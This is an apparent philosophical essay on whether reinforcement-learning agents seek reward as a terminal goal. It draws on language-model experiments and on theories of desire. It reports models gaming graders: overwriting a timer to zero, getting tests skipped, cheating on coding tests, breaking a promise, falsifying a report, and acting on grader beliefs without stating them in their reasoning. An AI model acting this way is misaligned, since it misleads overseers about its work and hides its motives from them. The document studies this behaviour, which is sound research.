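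A model that gets difficult tests skipped may not have a general interest in passing tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model could learn the narrow trick of marking difficult tests so that the computer skips them, without representing reward at all.

Some cases are hard to classify. In one, a model that was supposed to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This was reward tampering if the timer was part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer only supplied information to the reward function, as the bin sensor does.

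Reading a model's reasoning gives only limited evidence of what it wants, because the word "reward" is ambiguous and models can act on beliefs about grading without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the automated process that scores outputs. The two versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing any reasoning about the grader.

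The reverse also happens. A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's findings about one of its models, which was aware of graders without writing this down. Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns that represented the grader, the model dropped some stylistic habits that graders encouraged and its reward fell, but bad behaviour did not increase much. The patterns influenced the model's behaviour, but mostly in superficial ways.

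### Biases the model never practised

One way to test whether a model has a general interest in its score is to see what it does when it gets a new opportunity to raise it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human judges. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

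The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as higher scores for film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. They then collected pairs of answers, one exploiting many biases and one exploiting few, and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the first. This method makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of them applied or appeared.

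This second stage made the model exploit both the biases it had practised and the five held-out ones more. A version that had only copied high-scoring answers generalized less well. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the network that appeared when the model exploited several quite different biases. In the original model, the same pattern appeared mainly on technical and scientific text.

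A goal of pleasing reward models, combined with the documents' claims about them, would explain all this. Separate habits would not explain it, because the second stage never strengthened the five habits. But the model may instead have learned to do whatever the documents described, regardless of the score, and that general rule would also fit.

The study is mainly about the model's current goals, but its results also suggest that a list of the habits training strengthened would be a poor guide to those goals. This is a problem for anyone who applies the etiological test to each habit separately. The results don't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce such a goal, because the researchers set out to create it.

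### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its grader should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. The simplest test is to put a hint about the grader in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of o3 reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. This example closely resembles Turner's choice between reward and the task.

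*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this game. To check whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint, the researchers changed the name of the field that contained it. The model followed hints labelled "reward" and, increasingly over training, "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss". Late in training, it followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. The model still followed some hints when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning, and it sometimes decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

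That last response shows the weakness of putting hints in prompts. Models often reason at length about what the prompt is for. Højmark and colleagues found cases where a model recognized the test and sided with users because it thought the real graders would reward that. Such a model would look indifferent to graders even though it was trying to earn their reward.

They instead change what the model believes before the test begins, by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which graders have some preference, such as for single quotation marks in code. The documents describe what graders reward but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

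A single belief isn't enough, because a model that hears that graders like single quotes may conclude that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred a certain style of code. It decided that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and a rival D, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse this. The measure is

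> R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the copy's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, the logarithm of R/(1 − R), instead of the rates themselves.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify whom each was trained to please. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, since the starting model already leaned towards the grader.

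They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents about authorities. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

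In the most striking experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish its programming task without that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The last column of this table converts the rates into log-odds:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
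|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The 9% figure is especially relevant to Turner's criterion because it comes from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. That copy kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though this meant not finishing the task. In a second experiment, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the late version again acted on its belief about what the grader rewarded.

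The same pattern appeared in a model that Redwood Research, another safety organization, trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points on one feature, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model that Redwood trained this way, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence of growth comes from only one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on documents may change more than the intended beliefs, and a small gap may only mean that the model didn't recall the documents during the tasks. But faults in the documents can't easily explain why the late version responded so much more than the early one, since both were fine-tuned on the same documents.

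The study tests what each version now responds to, but comparing them also matters for the argument about reward. Reinforcement learning shaped both versions, so according to that argument, reward is the only terminal goal either could have acquired from it. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect one version to follow the grader so much more closely than the other.

### Why more training might make the difference

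A simple model shows how reward-seeking could spread during training. Suppose that in each attempt at a task, the agent either works out what will earn reward and does that, or relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the chance that it thinks about reward, s₁ its average reward when it does, and s₂ its average reward when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

> p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂

If a single parameter sets the log-odds of p, the gradient with respect to that parameter is

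> p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)

Suppose thinking about reward is rare but useful, with p at 0.01, s₁ at 0.6 and s₂ at 0.4. The gradient is then about 0.002, so the habit grows slowly, and the agent may well improve its ordinary skills first. Once s₂ reaches 0.6, the gradient is zero and training no longer favours thinking about reward.

With a hundred such tasks, the habit may carry over from each task to all the others while ordinary skills don't. If so, the hundred gradients add up to about 0.2, and the habit is much more likely to take over before the skills catch up. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more tasks it needs to take over.

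In simulations where tasks differ in difficulty and similarity, the result is much the same, provided that thinking about reward earns more on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. Turner and his critics disagree about whether those two conditions hold. The model assumes them, so it can't settle the disagreement, but it shows what researchers would have to measure. It also treats reward-seeking as a disposition that may or may not develop, whereas the conclusion of the etiological argument is the same whether p ends up at 0.01 or 0.99.

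### Seeking reward for its own sake

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it values the grader's approval, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Either motive could produce the late version's behaviour.

In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one side argues that the behaviour points to a simple interest in the current reward, because a model with long-term plans would try to look trustworthy and wouldn't openly disobey a user for the sake of a hint. The other side replies that "we can't tell what it is". The model had not yet had any safety training, so it had no particular reason to think that openly chasing reward would have bad consequences for it. Developers also rarely retrain a model from scratch because it cheated in a toy game. A model with a long-term aim could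 have learned that chasing reward usually works and stopped thinking about why.

The reply seems right about this evidence, although it doesn't make the long-term aim likely. A better test would use a grader with no power over the model. If the model believed that its weights were final and that nobody would act on the grade, it would have no reason to seek the grade as a means to something else. A model that wanted the grade for its own sake would still try to get it. It would be difficult to make the model believe this, but someone could try with documents like those of Højmark and colleagues.

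### Turner's forecasts

In 2025, Turner turned his view into two forecasts. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. The first forecast fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward signal without the task done to the task done without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
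- It came to do so through standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and doesn't just find unintended ways to complete the task.

The second forecast is about the cause. It fails only if the first one fails and there is also evidence that the model wasn't imitating what it had read about AI. For example, the result might recur in a model that had never seen text about AI, or persist after stereotypes about badly behaved AI were removed. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count.

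The late version of o3 comes close to meeting the first condition, since it followed the grader in about nine out of ten runs, whatever the documents said. But those runs come from one kind of task, and the model had read the researchers' documents first. It also doesn't meet the third condition, because it did what it thought the grader would reward and did not interfere with the reward signal. The third condition is stricter than Turner's definition, under which an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward. A model could therefore fit his definition while his forecast remained correct.

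One reply to Turner is that models like o3 want to "solve the task", in a sense that is closer to reward than to what people intend. They sometimes do things that training never rewarded, such as interfering with the code that tests their work, if that fits their idea of solving the task. On this view, they probably wouldn't seize the reward signal if they could. This would also explain why o3 gave up its programming task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, since honestly reporting failure may then have become the way to solve the task.

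If this is right, the model seeks whatever would count as success, rather than what the user wants or the number in the training computer. We could distinguish this from a desire for reward by telling the model that nobody will score its work. A model that wants to succeed by the grader's standard should still try to meet it, while a model that wants reward would have nothing to gain. The model's reasoning may also help distinguish the two. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), some requests open with the user claiming to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer.

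## Historical tests that allow more than one terminal goal

Experiments with coins, hints and graders show what an agent seeks now, and we can interpret them without the etiological test. But an agent's history might still explain why it has its goals and what counts as failing at them. Applied strictly, the test disqualified every goal except reward, and the easiest way to avoid that result was to stop using history to decide which goals are terminal. A repaired test would have to count at least one other goal as terminal without also counting every step towards that goal.

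We can try repairs to the training-history test on the robot that learned to use a charger. The charger has a stored value of 0.9 because a charged robot can put the next can in the bin. Most people would say the robot wants trash in the bin and charges its battery as a means to that.

### What learning recruits

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to show how an animal's thoughts can help to cause what it does. Butlin explains the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Three things are then true:

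- The state occurs when there are red pellets in front of the bird.
- The bird has learned to peck when it is in that state.
- It learned this partly because the state goes together with red pellets.

For Dretske, learning has recruited the state as an indicator of red pellets, and a bird in that state thinks there are red pellets in front of it. The robot meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activity in its network occurs when a bin is below the gripper, and training connected that pattern to releasing the can because of that correlation.

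This explains what the bird thinks but not what it wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske held that desires determine which states of affairs drive learning from reward, though he didn't build a complete theory of desire on this idea. On this view, a basic desire is a desire for the result that reinforces behaviour, so the bird wants tasty food and the robot wants trash in the bin.

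Food reinforces the bird's pecking through the nerves from its tongue. If someone cut those nerves, food would stop reinforcing the pecking, but we wouldn't conclude that the bird had only ever wanted activity in them. Similarly, trash in the bin reinforced the learner's behaviour through the sensor cable. It stopped doing so when the technician unplugged the cable, but that doesn't show that reward was the learner's only terminal goal.

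The charger is a harder case for Dretske. Some pattern in the network correlates with a low battery, and training connected that pattern to driving to the charger. Dretske can explain why the robot drives to the charger and why it releases cans over the bin, but not what makes it true that the robot charges *in order to* bin cans. *Content, intention, and explanation* similarly argues that even if Dretske's theory accounts for individual behaviours, it has difficulty with long sequences in which each part contributes to reaching a goal.

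Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets them, because training connected a pattern correlated with pandas to the output "panda". Butlin therefore also requires the learning process to respond to what an output makes possible later. This would connect charging with binning, but through cumulative reward, which Butlin treats as the standard of success for the whole system. If charging is a means because it leads to more reward later, binning seems to be a means for the same reason.

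The bin sensor raises another problem, because engineers gave it the function of indicating trash. Daniel Dennett asked why a state has to get such a function from learning when evolution or design could provide it. A simple answer, which Butlin finds unsatisfying, is that thermostats would count as agents if design were enough. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. The robot is a counterexample to the second premise, since engineers built it but its habits came from learning. But on this account, what the robot wants still depends partly on what engineers designed its sensor to detect.

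### Treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, whose doctoral adviser was Dretske, developed the idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). In this theory, to desire something intrinsically, or for its own sake, is to treat it as a reward for purposes of learning. The reward is a thing such as food, not the signal it produces.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes an example that Schroeder later used with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a step back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If the smile causes his brain to release a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he wanted the smile. He probably wanted it as a sign of approval, which he wants for its own sake. The signal makes the smile a reward for him, but it is not another thing he wants.

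By the same reasoning, trash in the bin is the robot's terminal goal. The reward function responds to trash in the bin and not to the function's own output, so the reward signal isn't a goal. If the engineers also rewarded the robot for watering a plant, it would have two terminal goals. The theory still allows goals that resemble reward. Engineers rewarded DQN with the game score, so DQN's goal would be a high score.

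The charger also affects learning. Suppose driving towards it has an estimated value of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving at a charger worth 0.9 produces an error of 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31, so the estimate for driving rises. But the charger doesn't count as a reward if we add a condition described in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*. Under this condition, a desire is intrinsic only if representations of its object can keep sending reward signals without a continuing association with anything else. The charger fails because its value almost disappeared after seven visits that didn't lead to a can. Trash in the bin meets the condition because the reward function outputs 1 whatever happens next.

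Unplugging the cable also stops trash from producing reward, but it does so by damaging the reward system, as a brain injury might. The charger loses its value while the reward system is working normally. This difference gives us a principled way to distinguish the charger from trash in the bin, even though the robot learned to seek both through the same signal.

However, Schroeder's theory is about how an agent learns now, which has strange consequences at the start of training and after it ends. On its first day, the robot moves almost at random, but the theory implies that it already wants trash in the bin because its reward function is in place. Years later, when its policy is frozen and it gets no reward signal, the theory implies that it wants nothing, even though it cleans floors expertly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on such a theory, a creature that could neither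 move nor feel could still want sunny days.

The frozen robot then has no more desires than Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he finds. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. The robot's history gives us a reason to treat it differently. The robot puts cans in bins because of what happened when it did so before, whereas Quinn gives Radioman only the disposition. Butlin makes a similar choice about agency. He asks whether learning explains what a system does, so on his view a system gradually becomes an agent during training and remains one after engineers freeze it. He prefers this to the view that an agent is anything that can learn in the right way, which would include untrained systems and exclude frozen ones.

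We can change Schroeder's theory in the same way and put it in the past tense:

> A learned goal is terminal if training treated it as a reward, and instrumental if training strengthened it only because it led to something training treated as a reward.

Under this test, trash in the bin is a terminal goal and charging is an instrumental one, even in a frozen robot. The test also gives "in its own right" a meaning without making reward the only terminal goal. But the results now depend on how the engineers wrote the reward function. If they add a reward of 0.1 for gripping a can to make learning easier, gripping becomes a terminal goal, even if the robot ends up with the same habits.

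Such verdicts can be far from what we expect, as Schroeder's own treatment of food shows. Our interest in food varies with hunger, so he concludes that we want it only as a means to keeping things like blood sugar and salt near their proper levels. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants more than this for its own sake. Suppose the engineers reward the robot for binning cans only when more than five are on the floor. By Schroeder's reasoning, its terminal goal might be to keep the floor fairly clear, and getting trash into the bin would be a means to that.

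### Expected reward

A person can also acquire new terminal goals. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly and Schroeder think the reward system causes new intrinsic desires to form. The robot can't acquire any in this way, because it can only learn what to expect, and nothing it learns changes its reward function.

The reward system tracks how much reward is arriving and how much to expect next. Pober thinks we should look for desire in the expectation, because a desire has to move us before we get what we want. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys could get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first, the learning signal in their brains came when they received the juice. Once they had mastered the task, the signal came when the light blinked and no longer when they received the juice.

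Pober concludes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding, where the expectation comes from the reward system and not just from a belief. In his example, Homer loved a particular kind of chocolate bar as a child. Decades later he unwraps one, his mouth watering, and finds it much too sweet. Pober says Homer wanted the bar, whereas Schroeder would have to say he wanted a certain taste and mistakenly believed the bar would provide it.

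Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this approach because expectations can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a single representation can be used in both ways. If you expect sunshine tomorrow and also want it, a grey morning is a reason to give up the expectation but not the desire. Similarly, the robot's stored value of 0.9 is an estimate that can be too high, and it also makes the robot drive to the charger.

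On this view, the charger is like the blinking light. Pober warns against equating such cues with instrumental desires. They are more like signs of a desire, so the robot's response to the charger could be part of its desire for trash to be in the bin. But he adds that we can come to desire a cue for its own sake. We can't tell from the number 0.9 whether the robot has come to desire the charger in this way.

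The choice between the theories affects how we judge addicts. Pober and his opponents agree that addiction makes the reward system expect too much from a drug. Arpaly and Schroeder say this adds motivation beyond the addict's intrinsic desire and so makes the addict less blameworthy. Pober counts the added motivation as part of the desire. Suppose a fault raised the charger's stored value to 5 and the robot began to charge all day. The robot's desires would have changed by Pober's standard but not by Schroeder's.

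### The nearest selected effect

A third repair could be based on Fagerberg and Garson's rule that a part's only function is its nearest effect. A learned goal would be terminal if it were the nearest effect that training selected a disposition for. Reward is never the nearest effect of the robot's habits, so it wouldn't be a terminal goal.

Unfortunately, most of the robot's subgoals, such as being at the charger and holding the can, would be terminal goals. Trash in the bin would be a terminal goal only if we counted it as a goal of the robot as a whole.

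The number of terminal goals would also depend on how finely we divide the robot's behaviour. Going to the charger might count as one disposition or as three, for turning, driving and docking. The same weights in a network can affect many movements, so we may not be able to tell which division is right by inspecting them.

Artiga allows one mechanism to have both a near function and a distant one. We could therefore say that the robot's charging habit has the near function of getting it to the charger and the distant function of getting trash in the bin, and call only the distant one a terminal goal. This is the result we wanted, but the distinction gives us no reason to stop at trash in the bin. Artiga's own distant function for learning from reward is to increase the animal's fitness, which is even further along the chain than reward.

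### A mixed test

Garson separates what a desire is for from what keeps it going, which suggests dividing the work between history and present structure:

Training history determines what a learned goal is aimed at, but whether the agent has that goal only as a means to another depends on how the agent works now.

An agent's history can help identify what it wants, because what it is disposed to do isn't always what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. If a desire were simply a disposition to act, he would want to double fault. Millikan and Papineau avoid this conclusion by saying that desires have the function of producing actions that satisfy them, and causing double faults isn't the function of his belief.

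An agent's present structure is a better guide to whether a goal is instrumental. According to the same encyclopedia, we form instrumental desires by reasoning, consciously or not, from something we already want and a belief about what would make it more likely. The desire is stronger if we want the end more or think the means more useful. A robot that plans might likewise calculate the value of charging as 0.9 times the value of a can in the bin. If an engineer changed the value of a can in the bin from 1 to 0, the value of charging would drop to 0 before the robot moved.

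The mixed test can also count trash in the bin as a means to reward, if a particular robot works that way. If a planning robot learns that the sensor cable is unplugged and immediately loses interest in cans, it was apparently binning them for the signal. If it still wants to bin them, trash in the bin may be a terminal goal. Two robots with the same training record could therefore have different terminal goals, as the language-model experiments gave us reason to expect.

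The robot that stores values is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer sets its stored value for releasing cans over the bin to 0 but leaves the value of charging at 0.9. The robot still drives to the charger as readily as before and fills its battery, but it no longer uses the charge to bin cans. Its pursuit of charging didn't depend on any present belief about cans, so charging is a terminal goal by the belief-based definition.

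But that value came entirely from cans in the bin, and if the robot is still learning, the value will fade once charging leads to nothing. This makes the charger's stored value hard to classify as either terminal or instrumental. Reward maintained it, much as pleasure maintains terminal desires in Garson's theory of reinforcement hedonism. Yet it also looks instrumental, because the robot would never have acquired it if charging hadn't led to something else.

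We could try to settle this by asking where each value came from. Charging earns no reward, so in Q-learning its value comes entirely from the value of a later action. If the job ends when the can lands in the bin, the value of releasing the can comes entirely from reward. We could then call charging instrumental, because its value comes from another of the robot's values, and trash in the bin terminal, because the value of releasing the can doesn't.

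This works for Q-learning but not for every method of reinforcement learning. Butlin describes Monte Carlo control, in which the system averages the total reward that followed each action. If the robot charges and then bins a can, the discounted total is 0.9 after charging and 1 after releasing the can. Q-learning reaches the same values, but here both come directly from reward. Two robots could therefore have the same values and behave in the same way, yet only one would have charging as a terminal goal under this version of the test. It is hard to believe that a robot's terminal goals depend on how it calculated these values.

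We could add a third category for goals that an agent acquired as means and now pursues without any belief about what they lead to. This would be better than forcing the stored value into a category that doesn't fit it, but "terminal" and "instrumental" would no longer cover every goal. Using training history to determine a goal's content also has a drawback. In CoinRun, training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so under the mixed test its goal would be the coin even when it ran past it.

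The four tests treat the robot quite differently:

| Test | Trash in the bin | The charger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: the result that reinforces | Terminal | A learned habit with no clear link to binning | Doesn't explain how one action serves another |
| Schroeder: what the agent treats as a reward | Terminal while the robot can learn, or always in the past-tense version | Not terminal | Rewards that engineers add to help learning create terminal goals |
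| Nearest selected effect | Not the goal of any single habit | Terminal | Makes almost every subgoal terminal |
| Mixed test | Terminal unless the robot seeks it for the sake of reward | Instrumental if the robot plans, unclear if it stores values | We have to examine how the agent works now |

### A duplicate with no history

Millikan's accidental double resembles swampman, a philosophical example of a perfect replica of a living adult that appears by chance in a swamp. Swampman walks into town and orders lunch, but no learning or selection explains why he does so. If goals depend on history, he seems to have no goals. Butlin accepts a version of this result, that swampman would not immediately be an agent.

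The objection doesn't apply to ordinary copies of a robot. If engineers copy a trained policy into a thousand new robots, training still explains what each of them does, so a historical test can let them inherit the original's goals. The robot's equivalent of swampman would be a network whose weights were set by a random number generator and happened to match the original's exactly. This is far too unlikely to matter in practice, but such a robot would charge its battery and put cans in the bin just as the original does, and we would predict its behaviour in the same way.

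The mixed test gives a particularly odd result here. If the lucky robot plans, its present workings show that it charges as a means to something else. But it has no training history, so nothing determines what that is. Schroeder's own theory may do better, because the duplicate could have a reward system that works like the original's. A follower of Dretske would still ask how the duplicate's internal states could represent trash without a history of learning or design.

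Butlin's word "immediately" suggests that a duplicate could become an agent by learning. But the lucky robot already has the right values. When it releases a can over the bin, the reward and the value it expected are both 1, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. If learning has to change a disposition to explain it, the robot may put cans in bins for years without becoming an agent. Butlin also describes training as preserving weights that have the right effects, so he could say that the robot becomes an agent once rewards have kept its weights as they are. Either way, becoming an agent wouldn't change the robot's behaviour.

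This is easier to accept if, like Butlin, we want a standard of success. Nobody trained the lucky robot to do anything, so it may not be failing when it drops a can. It is much harder to accept as an account of what someone wants. If a father's exact duplicate had formed by accident last night, he would sit up with the sick daughter just as the father would. Millikan could compare the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, but it would be strange to say that he doesn't want the girl to get better.
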